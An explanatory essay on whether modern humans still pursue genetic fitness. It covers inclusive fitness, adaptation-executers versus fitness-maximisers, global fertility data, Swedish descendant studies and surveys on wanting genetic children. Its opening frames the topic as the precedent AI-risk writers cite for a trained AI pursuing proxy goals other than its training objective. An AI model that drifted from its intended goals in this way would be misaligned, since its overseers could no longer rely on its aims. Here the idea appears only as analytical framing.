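# Do Modern Humans Still Pursue Genetic Fitness?

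## What does it mean to pursue genetic fitness?

Genetic fitness is a measure of how successfully an organism passes on its genes relative to others in its population. Natural selection favours inherited traits that raise fitness, and over a very long time it produced the human body and mind. Many people now live in conditions their ancestors never met, with reliable contraception and plenty of food and money, and they have small families. Biologists and anthropologists have argued since at least the 1980s over what this shows about human motives. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence later took up the case because it looks like a precedent. In their account, selection optimised humans for fitness, humans went after other things once circumstances changed, and a trained AI system might do the same. Judging whether this account describes humans accurately requires evidence from birth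 records, fertility clinics and genetic studies, and a clear definition of "pursue", which people use in several ways.

### Fitness, inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

The anthropologist Donald Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, follows the biologist Alan Grafen in treating fitness as a property of a design, meaning the average number of offspring produced by animals built in a given way. The usual shorthand, the number of offspring an individual has, is nearly right, but that number depends a lot on luck. A healthy man killed by a falling tree at nineteen leaves no children, and his genes may have had nothing to do with it. People also speak of one person's fitness, usually meaning the gene copies that person actually passed on. Both uses are fine as long as nobody confuses them.

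An individual's genes can reach the next generation through other relatives as well as through children, since relatives carry many of the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton included this in a broader measure called inclusive fitness, and *The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch, 2017) sets out his calculation. It begins with the number of adult offspring an individual produces, excluding the effects of help or harm from others. It then adds the effects of the individual's own behaviour on the reproduction of others, each multiplied by relatedness, the chance that two individuals share a gene by recent descent. Relatedness is 1/2 between parent and child and between full siblings, and 1/4 between an aunt or uncle and a niece or nephew. The definition specifies recent descent because humans share most of their DNA even with chimpanzees, whereas selection acts on variants that differ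 within a population, which close relatives are unusually likely to share.

Under this recipe, a man with eleven nephews gets credit only for those who would not have existed without him. Counting all eleven is a common mistake.

Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which selection favours a trait that costs its bearer something and helps someone else:

rB > C

Here C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number of extra offspring the other party gains, and r is the relatedness between them. Suppose a woman can either have one more child or spend those years helping her full sister raise three children who would otherwise have died. Then C is 1, B is 3 and r is 1/2, so rB is 1.5, which is greater than C, and a disposition to help in these circumstances would spread. If the help saved only one child, rB would be 0.5 and selection would act against the disposition; the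 break-even point is two children. Counting gene copies directly gives the same result. Any particular gene of hers has a 1/2 chance of turning up in her own child and a 1/4 chance of turning up in each of her sister's, so her sister's three children would carry 3/4 of a copy on average, compared with 1/2 for the child she did not have.

Biologists have argued fiercely over inclusive fitness, and Birch thinks the critics are right about several things. In its most general form, Hamilton's rule is close to a tautology. It splits the total change in a trait into two parts, so the change is positive when their sum is positive, much as a candidate wins a US presidential election if and only if the state results add up to more than 269 electoral votes. Treating inclusive fitness as a property of one individual also requires that the effects of different individuals add together, and that each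 effect depends only on the genes of whoever caused it. These assumptions fail in real cases. For example, an animal that gives an alarm call reveals its position to predators, so it may benefit less from the calls of others.

Birch's defence is that these complications almost disappear when selection acts on very small differences, which is how Hamilton thought complex adaptations arise. Under that kind of selection, a small change counts as an improvement if it increases inclusive fitness. Birch regards the further claim that organisms end up as good maximisers of inclusive fitness as a conjecture that may hold in some populations some of the time. This matters for the human case because arguments that modern humans fail to pursue fitness often assume that our ancestors pursued it more or less perfectly, and the theory does not guarantee that they did.

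### Three things "pursuing fitness" can mean

A person has the explicit aim of genetic fitness if they want copies of their genes to exist as an end in itself and act on that wish. Hardly anyone has this aim, and until recently nobody could have. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) points out in *Thou Art Godshatter* that no human being had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. A duke who insisted on heirs of his own blood perhaps came close without knowing the biology, but he cared about his title and family line, and he probably had no comparable interest in his cousins' children.

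Some drives lead people to have children or care for kin, including sexual desire, the wish for a baby, the fierce attachment most parents feel, and affection for nephews. The objects of these drives are proxies, meaning things people want that led to reproduction in ancestral conditions. Status is also a proxy. Some proxies are much more closely tied to passing on genes than others.

Finally, there are results. A person's behaviour either spreads their genes or does not, whatever they had in mind.

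A hypothetical example shows how explicit aims, drives and results can differ. Marta grows up in a rich country in the 1970s and 1980s. She takes the contraceptive pill from nineteen to thirty-four because she likes sex and her work. Then she badly wants a child. She has a daughter at thirty-six, then tries for a second and fails. She is devoted to her sister's two boys, and she lends her sister the money that makes a third child affordable. Marta never aims to pass on her genes, but she has the drives that lead people to do so. She desires a partner, longs for a baby, loves her daughter and spends money on her kin. She has one child of her own, and if the loan made the difference, her third nephew counts as another half in Hamilton's units, for a total of 1.5. If she had started at twenty and kept going, she might have had five or six children, though only data can show how far real people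 fall short of the number they could have.

If Marta had lived on a farm in 1750, without the pill, she might have married at twenty-two, had seven children and buried three. Her desires would have been the same, and she still would not have been thinking about genes, but the results would have been different.

Each meaning requires different evidence. To study the explicit aim, a researcher can ask people what they want or, better, watch what they do when they can spread copies of their genes without the things that normally accompany this, or the reverse. Drives show up in preferences and in what people will sacrifice. Symons's list of useful evidence for one hypothesis about sexual attraction includes questionnaires, literary works, the ethnographic record, the effects that cosmetics aim at, and above all cross-cultural studies designed to test it. Measuring results requires counts of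 surviving children and of the difference people make to their relatives' families.

Reproductive results cannot settle questions about drives, and Symons gives several reasons why. If fever helps mammals fight infection, the animals with the highest fevers may still have the fewest offspring, because they were the sickest to begin with. A trait can be associated with large families only because some third factor causes both. Comparisons among the living leave out everyone who died. An advantage too small for any study to detect can still matter enormously over thousands of generations. Symons was arguing against researchers who took a high birth count as proof of an evolved drive, but by the same reasoning, a low birth count does not show that the drive has gone.

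### Adaptation-executers or fitness-maximisers?

People who study human behaviour in evolutionary terms argued for a long time about how drives relate to results. Evolutionary psychologists, in the narrow sense of the term, made up one side. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology*, they regard the mind as a collection of mechanisms that exist today because they solved recurrent problems for our ancestors.

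John Tooby and Leda Cosmides were the leading theorists on that side. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), they argued, roughly, that present conditions cannot explain an organism's design, because its genes are fixed at conception and were shaped by earlier selection, which had no foresight. On their account, the organism runs its inherited programmes on whatever inputs the present supplies. If the resulting behaviour promotes fitness today, and not by coincidence, it does so because the present resembles the past in the respects those programmes depend on. The programmes keep running even when the present differs from the past in those respects.

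Tooby and Cosmides' best example comes from Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements that raised unrelated children together in small groups from infancy. As adults, these children tended to have no sexual interest in one another. Humans appear to have a mechanism that treats anyone they grew up closely with in early childhood as a sibling. In ancestral groups this rule was fairly reliable and kept people from inbreeding, but in the kibbutzim it also applied to unrelated children. Avoiding a suitable partner because you shared a nursery does nothing for your fitness, and they say that whether it does is irrelevant to explaining the behavior.

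Symons describes smoking among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. About half the men and a third of the women smoked recently introduced tobacco and cannabis. To earn a twelve-hour supply, some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked home again. The habit damaged their health, and the men who smoked were poorer, in a society where richer men were more likely to find wives. Symons sees no reason to expect a hidden benefit, though a researcher who expects behaviour to be adaptive has to look for one. The case is informative because the drugs act on brain chemistry that evolved for other purposes.

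Evolutionary psychologists summarise this by saying that organisms are adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximisers. *Sage of Sex and Psyche* (Quillette, 2025), an obituary essay on Symons, applies the idea to reproduction. Selection can only favour genes for brains whose desires, over the long run and in past environments, led to surviving offspring. It cannot adjust what a living brain does. It is therefore unsurprising that people still want sex when they use contraception, and that men do not secretly add their sperm to sperm banks.

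Human behavioural ecologists and many sociobiologists took the other side and tested whether behaviour is adaptive now. Robin Dunbar, whom Tooby and Cosmides quote at length, thought that the variety of social systems could come from applying a single rule, something like "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", in different circumstances. Austin Hughes thought it methodologically weak to explain present behaviour by past advantages when its present consequences can be measured. Their approach has advantages. Researchers can count children but cannot observe the Pleistocene. Humans are also flexible, and the approach's predictions often hold. Foraging animals, for instance, come fairly close to the mathematical optimum for when to leave a depleted patch of food.

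Tooby and Cosmides accept that matches between behaviour and fitness are worth finding, and that imagining organisms as maximisers can help generate hypotheses. But they argue that such a match needs explaining and does not itself explain anything. They also think the method makes it too easy to conclude that a behaviour is adaptive. A researcher committed to the view that behaviour is adaptive today could explain the kibbutz children's behaviour by proposing that strangers are easier to deceive and so make better mates. If that failed, the researcher could keep adding variables until the behaviour came out adaptive.

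The two camps are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Alexander (1979), a prominent advocate of the maximising view, identified a person's best interest with reproductive success "or, in our current, novel, rapidly changing environment, surrogates of reproductive success". If pursuing surrogates counts as maximising fitness, this view is hard to tell apart from the claim that people pursue proxies for fitness.

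The evolutionary psychologists have the stronger argument about why Marta wants what she wants. Their theory also implies that behaviour will go on promoting fitness wherever present conditions still resemble past ones. Symons is explicit that an environment is "evolutionarily novel" if at least one relevant feature has moved outside its historical range, even if others have not. How much human reproductive behaviour still promotes fitness is therefore an open empirical question, and answering it requires measuring reproductive success, as behavioural ecologists do.

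### Vining's problem

Daniel Vining's 1986 review, *Social versus reproductive success*, found that in contemporary urbanised societies people with more wealth, success and measured aptitude had fewer children. This is hard to reconcile with what Vining called the fundamental postulate of sociobiology, that individuals exploit favourable environments to increase their genetic representation in the next generation. If they did, people with more wealth and success should have more children. The one exception was the generation that had its children between 1935 and 1960, a period of rising fertility. Generations before and after it showed the inverse pattern, but Vining observed that sociobiologists most often cited this one in support of their postulate.

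This is a sharper difficulty than small families alone would be. A couple might have two children because two is all they can afford to raise well, and a maximiser could sensibly do the same. It is much harder to explain along those lines why the people who could most easily afford a third child were the least likely to have one. (Whether that pattern still holds is a separate question, and the answer differs between men and women and between countries.)

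A follower of Symons can reply that none of this is surprising, since modern cities are a novel environment in which the old drives misfire. That seems right as far as it goes, but "novel environment" can excuse any failure after the fact. The kibbutz explanation is good because it identifies a particular mechanism and the particular input that triggered it in error, and an explanation of low fertility among the successful should do the same. The contraceptive pill cannot be the full explanation, because it only arrived in 1960 and Vining's inverse pattern also appears in people who had their children before 1935. Something else must have contributed, perhaps older methods of birth control, the expense of keeping up a social position, or the many other things a prosperous person can do. Vining's comparison also covers only fertility, so it misses whatever the rich did for their relatives'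 families, and it does not measure what anybody wanted.

### The total-divergence claim

The total-divergence claim is that human behaviour stopped tracking genetic fitness once conditions changed. Yudkowsky gives the classic argument for it. Long before any animal could plan far ahead, brains learned from rewards for things that went along with reproduction, such as eating fat, building nests, helping siblings and having sex. When human ancestors evolved the ability to reason about distant consequences, they used it to get more of the same rewards. To produce a creature that cared only about inclusive fitness, and ate, loved and had sex purely as means to that end, selection would have had to rebuild the whole motivational system at once, but it works by small modifications. So selection for fitness alone produced what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire", and people now satisfy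 those desires with chocolate, recorded Bach and sex with birth control, whether or not any of it helps them reproduce.

Those who argue that modern humans do not pursue genetic fitness accept that people care about children. Yudkowsky lists love of sons and daughters among the shards, next to the taste for sugar. Others grant that many people want children very much, but answer that this is not a concern for genes. A mother would still love her son if he could somehow swap his DNA for another substrate. Hardly anyone would give up enjoying music or scenery for a few more descendants, as a true fitness maximiser would.

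Those replies are convincing about the explicit aim, which nobody in the debate seriously contests. They are less decisive about drives and have almost no bearing on results. The claim that people's behaviour no longer tracks fitness is much stronger than the claim that they routinely trade fitness against other goods. Whether the weaker claim supports the stronger one depends on which desires people act on and how easily each can be satisfied without reproducing. Sweeteners satisfy a taste for sugar without the calories, and cheap condoms separate sex from conception. The wish to raise a child of one's own is harder to satisfy with a substitute. Adoption and donated eggs or sperm do separate parenthood from genes, but people who choose them usually know they are giving up a genetic link to the child.

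## How far do people today fall short of the number of children they could have?

The usual evidence that people have stopped pursuing fitness is that birth rates have fallen almost everywhere. Demographers mostly quote the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if today's birth rates at each age applied throughout her life. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the world's rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) lists similar estimates of 2.2 from the Population Reference Bureau, an American research group, and 2.29 from the US Census Bureau.

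In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argued that global fertility had probably dropped below replacement level, the number of births per woman that keeps a population the same size in the long run. They put that level at about 2.20 for the whole world, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. The UN projected 2.23 births per woman for 2026, but the economists think this misses recent declines in countries such as Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines. After adjusting for the latest birth registrations, they get 2.19 at most. They accept that a difference this small from replacement level could be measurement error.

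Replacement level is a little above two children per woman because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so 100 women need about 205 babies to have 100 daughters. Some daughters also die before they can have children, which raises it further. In rich countries, where few children die, it is about 2.1. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick use a higher figure for the world because mortality is higher in poor countries, as Aris (2026) explains in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

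The number of births per woman varies widely between countries. South Korea's rate was 0.80 in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026). Qazinform gives 0.87 for Thailand, 1.35 for Iran and 1.51 for Mexico in the same year. The United States was at 1.6 in 2024, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Fécondité mondiale* (2026), and Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory (2026), in *Births*, recorded a further 1 per cent fall in births per woman of childbearing age in 2025. Sub-Saharan Africa still averages close to four. La Nouvelle Tribune puts Chad at the top with seven, though that looks high. Low fertility is no longer confined to rich countries. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick write that the recent fall is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, in an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The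 Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026).

The total fertility rate describes a hypothetical woman, and it can mislead when people change the age at which they have children. If women postpone births, the yearly rate drops even if they end up having just as many children. Demographers call this a tempo effect, and it probably accounts for some of South Korea's very low figure. Women giving birth there were 33.8 years old on average in 2025, and the rate has recovered from 0.72 in 2023 (CNA, *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again*, 2026) to 0.88 in June 2026 (Xinhua, *S. Korea's births log double-digit growth for 6th month in June*, 2026). For fitness, the relevant measure is completed fertility, the number of children a person has had by the end of their reproductive years. It may turn out higher than 0.8 for today's young Koreans, but a woman who has her first child at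 33 has little time left to have five.

Fitness is relative, so a couple with two children is doing well in a population that averages one. A fertility rate below replacement therefore does not show that anyone is failing to pursue fitness. The relevant measure is the fitness shortfall, the gap between the number of gene copies a person passes on and the number they could pass on with the options they have.

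### Do small families pay off later?

Low fertility could involve no shortfall. Parents have limited time and money, so if children who get plenty of both go on to have larger families than children who get little, a small family might leave more descendants than a big one. Biologists call this the quantity-quality trade-off. According to *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, many evolutionary demographers have argued that modern low fertility may be adaptive for this reason, under conditions that include substantial economic rewards. The idea persists in *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, a review article that describes parents in industrialised countries as having fewer children to maximise those children's long-term reproductive success, although it also mentions research that favours large families.

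It helps to write the trade-off down. Suppose a parent has n children and each of them has g(n) children, where g may fall as n rises. The parent then has

n × g(n)

grandchildren. Two children with three each make six grandchildren, and five children with one each make five, so in that case the small family wins. But doubling the number of children pays off unless it cuts the size of each child's own family by more than half. A trade-off can therefore be real without being nearly steep enough to justify stopping at two. Children from large families could do worse at school and earn less, and their parents could still end up with many more grandchildren.

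Among poor farmers with high child mortality, a steep trade-off is quite plausible. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before modern healthcare, and found evidence of a trade-off. The modern case depends on whether the trade-off stays steep where almost every child survives.

Anthropologists Hillard Kaplan and Jane Lancaster of the University of New Mexico studied this question with colleagues among men in Albuquerque and published their results in 1995. The grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, describes a plan for structured interviews with a representative sample of 750 Anglo and Hispanic men over fifty, an age by which most men have finished having children. The interviews would cover how many children the men had and what they invested in each. Goodman, Koupil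 and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, cite the Albuquerque work and three other studies as showing that children from small families in modern populations get more education or wealth, but are no more likely to survive and do not have more children of their own. If g(n) does not rise when n falls, grandchildren increase roughly in proportion to children, and a man who stops at two will have fewer descendants than if he had more children.

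Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) also concluded that modern people appear to have fewer children, and to produce and consume more wealth, than would maximise their fitness. But Goodman and colleagues had reservations about the evidence, describing the Albuquerque sample as opportunistic. The sample included only men, and the follow-up stopped at their children, so a benefit that took several generations to appear would not have shown up.

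Goodman and colleagues used Swedish records to run a much longer test. They studied 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, excluding those who later emigrated. They knew the parents' social position and number of children, and used national registers to trace all the cohort's biological descendants up to the end of 2009. Only about 4 per cent of the cohort dropped out of the records. The parents had an average of 3.2 children, while the cohort members had 1.7, or 2.3 among those who had any.

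Later generations overlap in time, so counting great-grandchildren would favour families that reproduce young. The researchers instead estimated how many more children each living descendant could expect, given their age, sex and existing children, and multiplied that by the descendant's relatedness to the original cohort member. For example, a childless granddaughter who could expect 1.8 children would add 1/4 × 1.8, or 0.45. A daughter of sixty-five would add nothing, because her contribution had already passed to her children. The sum over all living descendants estimates the cohort member's long-term fitness.

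Having few children did bring social advantages. Cohort members from families with seven or more children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation lower than those from families with one or two. Their incomes were about a fifth of a standard deviation lower, and they were much less likely to go to university. Some of the disadvantage persisted among the parents' great-grandchildren. Well-off families gained the most from having few children.

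Having fewer children did not lead to more descendants. Goodman and colleagues plotted how many children each cohort member had against their grandchildren, their great-grandchildren and their estimated fitness. All three rose in an essentially straight line with the number of children, without flattening at the top, for people from high and low social positions alike. If a moderate family size were best, the line would have risen and then fallen. The best number of children for fitness was far above the average of 1.7. People who grew up in families of seven or more also had slightly higher estimated fitness than people from families of one or two, by 0.12 of a standard deviation.

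The correlation between number of children and long-term fitness was 0.84, but part of it is automatic because people with no children have no descendants. The linear relationship among people who did have children is better evidence. It agrees with earlier studies of US military personnel and German physicians, which followed families for only one generation. Bolund (2017) contrasts the Swedish finding with other research that reached different results, so the finding may not hold in every population.

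A defender of small families could reply that nobody assigned family sizes at random. Couples who had six children may have been unusually healthy or good at coping, and a typical couple who forced themselves to have six might have done worse. Goodman and colleagues adjusted for social position, the mother's age and several other factors, but they could not rule this out. The hidden differences between couples would have to be large, however, to mask a trade-off so steep that doubling the number of children left a couple with no more descendants in later generations, since the data showed no levelling off at all.

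The other reply is that four generations may be too few to show the benefit of wealth. Perhaps wealth helps a lineage only in a famine or a collapse, when rich lineages survive and poor ones die out, whereas Sweden stayed out of the Second World War and built a generous welfare state. The records cannot rule this out, but they show that the advantage fades quickly. Parents' social position accounted for 11.2 per cent of the variation in their children's education, 3.2 per cent in their grandchildren's and 1.6 per cent in their great-grandchildren's. Having few children as insurance would therefore work only if the disaster came soon.

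Kaplan argues that humans evolved to strive for wealth and status and to balance the number of their children against those goals, because for most of history wealth and status closely predicted whether children survived and reproduced. In a modern economy skills earn wages, so parents can always usefully spend more on each child, and almost all children survive anyway. The same evolved tendency therefore now leads people to have very few children. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists this next to a simpler explanation, that contraception has separated sex from reproduction and selection has never shaped minds to choose a family size. Both explanations treat low fertility as a departure from what would maximise fitness. Kaplan's fits Vining's pattern better, because that pattern is older than the pill.

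According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, behavioural ecologists have tended to assume that people in industrialised populations are unlikely to be maximising fitness, which may partly explain why they have studied these populations less than small-scale societies.

### How many children do people want?

People who have fewer children than they could may not want more, or may want more and fail to have them. For *The real fertility crisis* (2025), UNFPA, the United Nations agency for reproductive health, and the polling firm YouGov surveyed more than 14,000 adults online in 14 countries, ranging from South Korea to Nigeria. In every country, the most common number of children people wanted was two, which is well below Nigeria's actual birth rate. The online survey probably reached city dwellers and the better educated more than others in poorer countries, which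 may have affected the results.

People aged fifty and over gave the most useful answers, because their families are complete. Of these, 31 per cent had fewer children than they ideally wanted, 12 per cent had more, and 38 per cent had the number they wanted. The rest did not know or preferred not to say. Among people still of reproductive age, 11 per cent expected to have fewer than their ideal and 7 per cent expected to have more, but these figures are less informative because 45 per cent gave no definite answer.

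These percentages count people, not missing children. If everyone who missed their ideal missed it by one child, a hundred people over fifty would have 31 children too few and 12 too many, a net shortfall of 19, or about 0.2 of a child each. If those who fell short did so by two on average and the others still overshot by one, the shortfall would be 0.5 of a child each. In both cases, having exactly the number of children they wanted would raise people's average fertility by half a child or less.

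The gap is larger in South Korea, at 1.09 children per woman. CNA reports that the average ideal in a 2024 government survey was 1.89 children, while the fertility rate was 0.80 in 2025. The gap probably overstates how far Koreans will end up below their ideal, because having children later lowers the yearly rate and because naming an ideal number in a survey is easier than having that many children.

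UNFPA and YouGov also asked why people had, or expected to have, fewer children than they first wanted. The most common reason was financial limitations, which 39 per cent cited across the 14 countries and 58 per cent in South Korea. Across all 14 countries, 21 per cent cited unemployment or job insecurity, 19 per cent housing, 14 per cent the lack of a suitable partner and 12 per cent infertility or difficulty conceiving. Thirteen per cent said they had changed their minds.

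Financial limitations came up more often in Nigeria (32 per cent) than in Sweden (19 per cent), although Nigerians have far more children. When people say they can't afford another child, they usually mean that they can't have one and keep the kind of home, schooling and working life they think a family should have. That can be a good reason to stop at one. But a parent who cared only about descendants would move the children into one bedroom and have the next baby, so some of the "unwanted" shortfall reflects people weighing children against other things they want.

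According to census figures in NTD's *Births in United States Dropped Slightly in 2025, CDC Says*, 85 per cent of American women aged 20 to 24 and 23 per cent of those aged 35 to 39 had no children in 2024. These figures do not measure how many want to stay childless. Many of the younger women will have children later, and the older group includes women who never wanted a child, women who are still trying and women who have given up. UNFPA's survey gives some idea of how common giving up is. About 23 per cent of respondents had at some point wanted a child and felt unable to have one at the time they preferred, and more than 40 per cent of these eventually went without. So about one respondent in eleven gave up on having a child they wanted, though some of them had other children.

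Unwanted births work in the opposite direction. Nearly a third of respondents said that they or a partner had experienced an unintended pregnancy. *The "real fertility crisis"*, by the American advocacy group Population Connection, complains that news coverage concentrated on people with too few children and neglected unintended pregnancies. Both are serious problems for the people concerned. But an unplanned baby whom the parents raise adds as much to their genetic fitness as a planned one, so some of the fitness modern people achieve comes from births they were trying to avoid.

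### The shortfall in gene copies

A child carries half of each parent's genes, so two children carry, on average, one copy of each of a parent's genes. Any particular gene has a one in four chance of reaching both children and a one in four chance of reaching neither. With ten children, the chance that it reaches none of them is less than one in a thousand.

Measuring the shortfall also requires an estimate of how many children women could have. Seventy populations that did not deliberately limit births averaged 6.1 children per woman, while seventy that did limit births averaged 2.6. Demographers often use the Hutterites, a religious farming community in North America, as the upper benchmark. Married Hutterite women averaged about ten children in the mid-twentieth century. The table compares some present-day averages with these figures, assuming that every child survives.

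| Case | Children | Gene copies | Share of the Hutterite figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No children | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| South Korea, 2025 rate | 0.80 | 0.40 | 8% |
| Swedes born 1915–1929 | 1.7 | 0.85 | 17% |
| World average, UN estimate | 2.25 | 1.1 | 23% |
| Average without deliberate birth control | 6.1 | 3.05 | 61% |
| Hutterite women, mid-twentieth century | 10 | 5 | 100% |

By this measure, the average woman today passes on less than a quarter of the gene copies she could. The zero in the top row doesn't count the help a childless woman gives her relatives. Each extra niece or nephew born because of her help counts as a quarter of a copy, so she would need four or five to match the average woman and fewer than two to match the average South Korean woman.

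Very little of the shortfall comes from people having fewer children than they want. If ten children are possible, South Koreans fall 4.6 copies short. Having the 1.89 children they call ideal would add 0.55 of a copy and close about 12 per cent of the gap, or about a fifth if 6.1 children are possible. In most countries the unwanted part of the shortfall is probably a smaller share, because actual and desired family sizes are closer together. Better housing and cheaper childcare might help people have the second child they want, but would lead hardly anyone to have a seventh.

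The size of the shortfall depends heavily on which options count as available. The Hutterite figure assumes early marriage, no contraception and a community organised around large families, and few people in Seoul could live like that just by deciding to. If the options include only the children a couple could raise while keeping their home, both careers and the schooling they think a child needs, two may be close to the limit and the shortfall nearly disappears. This narrow definition helps explain why a particular couple stops at two. But it is a poor test of whether people pursue fitness above other things, because it excludes any children the couple could have by giving those things up, as a fitness maximiser would.

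Some people in the same societies have very large families, which suggests that having more children is a real option. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* found that one group of Chilean women past childbearing age had an average of 2.67 children, with a range from none to thirteen. Women of higher social position had fewer children, so lack of money cannot explain why they did not have more.

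The number of children a person could have also depends on the age from which one counts. Marta passed on 0.75 of a gene copy through her one daughter and the nephew she helped make possible. At twenty, she might have gone on to have six children, which would have passed on three copies, so counting from then she fell short by three quarters. If one counts from thirty-four, when she stopped taking the pill, she fell short by very little, because she could not conceive a second time. Nearly all of her shortfall comes from the fourteen years in which she did not want a baby yet.

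Human populations grew very slowly for most of prehistory, so on average only a little over two of a woman's children can have lived to become parents themselves, however many she bore. The average parent therefore passed on about one copy of their genes, roughly the same as today. People now fall far short of the number of children they could have mainly because so many more children could survive. The possible number is higher still for men, who can father children with several women, and a sperm donor can have dozens without raising any of them.

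## Do people want children who are genetically their own?

Most parents raise their own genetic children, but this doesn't show that they care about genes, because conceiving is usually the easiest way to get a child. A couple who only wanted someone to love and bring up would also conceive. Better evidence comes from people who could raise, or do raise, a child who isn't genetically their own: infertile couples who could use donated eggs or sperm, people who adopt, and people who raise a partner's child.

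### What infertile couples prefer

*The importance of genetic parenthood for infertile men and women* (Hendriks, Peeraer and colleagues, 2017) reports on questionnaires sent to both partners of 201 heterosexual couples who had just had their first appointment at one of two Belgian fertility clinics. About half of the partners replied (104 women and 91 men). Of these, 98 per cent preferred a genetic child, but how strongly they preferred one varied a lot.

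| How important is it that the child is genetically yours? | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Crucial: I only want a genetic child | 30% | 42% |
| Important: I don't think I would want any other | 32% | 31% |
| Preferable: I would consider a non-genetic child if necessary | 36% | 26% |
| Not important | 3% | 1% |

More than 60 per cent of the women and more than 70 per cent of the men in the study doubted that they would want a child who wasn't genetically theirs. The difference between men and women disappeared once the researchers allowed for education, because people without a degree cared more about the genetic link and fewer of the men had a degree.

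The respondents didn't have to give up anything to answer this way. Few saw any reason to doubt that they could have a genetic child, and the women who did attached less importance to the genetic link. Fertility clinic patients are also a selected group, because couples who were equally happy to adopt might never have gone to a clinic. Hendriks and colleagues cite an American study in which infertile couples rated the importance of genetic parenthood at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for the general public. In surveys of the public in other countries, 35 per cent of Swedes and 78 per cent of Canadians considered a genetic tie important. The surveys were ten years apart and probably worded their questions differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that culture matters.

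Some groups care much less. In *Fertility preservation decision making amongst Australian transgender and non-binary adults*, only a third of the 244 people who answered the question thought genetic relatedness to their children was important. The share was 71 per cent among those who had taken steps to preserve their fertility. Those people had gone to some trouble for the chance to have a genetic child, so their answers are probably stronger evidence than most.

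Hendriks and colleagues also asked why people wanted a genetic child. Respondents rated thirty reasons, which the researchers grouped into categories and scored from 0 to 10. Experiencing a natural process, which included conceiving through sex and having a child who represented the union of both partners, scored highest at 6.1. Avoiding legal doubts or interference from a donor or birth parent scored 4.4, and protecting the couple's relationship scored 4.3. Passing on one's genes scored 3.5. Even that probably overstates interest in genes, because the category also included wanting to recognise oneself in the child and to know that one was fertile.

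Both men and women cared more about their partner's genetic link to the child than about their own. Half of the men would only accept a child who was genetically their partner's, and 42 per cent would only accept one who was genetically theirs. Someone who cared only about spreading their own genes would have no direct reason to mind whose genes made up the other half. They could have an indirect reason, since the researchers mention that a partner with a genetic link may be more likely to stay committed to the family. But a simpler reading is that people wanted a child who came from both of them.

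### How many people adopt?

Far more American women consider adopting than adopt. *Adoption-related Behaviors Among Women Aged 18–44 in the United States* (Ugwu and Nugent, 2018) reports that in a national survey from 2011 to 2015, 37.7 per cent of women had considered adopting, 1.2 per cent were currently trying to and 0.7 per cent had adopted. For 2015 to 2019 and a slightly wider age range, CDC's *Key Statistics from the National Survey of Family Growth* reports that 4.7 per cent of women had ever taken steps to adopt and 1.3 per cent had adopted. If the two surveys were directly comparable, about one in 29 women who had considered adoption would have adopted. A little over a quarter of those who took steps have adopted, and some of the others will still be in the process.

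Even these small figures overstate how many people adopt a stranger's child, because Ugwu and Nugent also count adoptions of a spouse's or relative's child. According to the CDC's *Who Adopts?*, 2.3 per cent of men aged 18 to 44 had adopted in 2002, compared with 1.1 per cent of women. The difference probably comes largely from men adopting their wives' children, since children more often live with their mothers after a separation.

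Infertility makes adoption more likely, but many people who seek to adopt have no known fertility problem. In Ugwu and Nugent's data, 3.3 per cent of women with current fertility problems were trying to adopt, compared with 0.9 per cent of other women. Their percentages imply that about one woman in seven had such a problem, so these women made up somewhat over a third of those seeking to adopt. Some of the rest were trying to adopt a child they already looked after, and others may have finished having children of their own. The figures don't show how many women sought to adopt before trying to conceive, but adoption of any kind is so rare that such women can't be more than a small minority.

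### Why do people prefer genetic children?

The adoption rate could be low because adopting is difficult. Adoption can be expensive and slow, there are fewer healthy infants than people who want them, and agencies can turn applicants down. A fertile couple can avoid all of this. These obstacles probably account for much of the drop between taking steps to adopt and finishing. But they don't explain the Belgian answers, since Hendriks and colleagues asked what kind of child people wanted without making the alternative expensive or slow. Nor do they explain why couples seek treatment with their own eggs and sperm when donated ones would give them a better chance of a baby.

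Wanting to be pregnant is a reason for a woman to reject adoption but not egg donation, because she can carry a child conceived from another woman's egg. This motive can't apply to men. In *Single fathers’ experiences of using egg donation and surrogacy*, many of the men valued the genetic tie, and one said he just wanted the baby "to be mine". Some had deliberately used one woman's egg and a different woman as the surrogate. This didn't increase their fitness, because a father passes on half of his genes whoever provides the egg. The men seem to have wanted a surrogate who would not see the baby as hers. Hendriks and colleagues' respondents similarly worried about outsiders with a claim on the child.

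Resemblance is harder to separate from genes because genes produce it. Four of the five men interviewed for *Views of male childhood cancer survivors on fertility preservation and restoration* wanted biological children, and their reasons included recognising themselves in the child and continuing the family name. The parents in *‘Doing’ kinship*, heterosexual couples who had used donors, mostly found genetics irrelevant to bonding with their children, but most thought it mattered for likeness between father and child. Most also wanted the same donor for all their children so that the siblings would be fully related, though this doesn't add to the parents' own gene copies. These parents care about family likeness and about their children being equally related to one another, and in a family without donors both come with the parents' genes.

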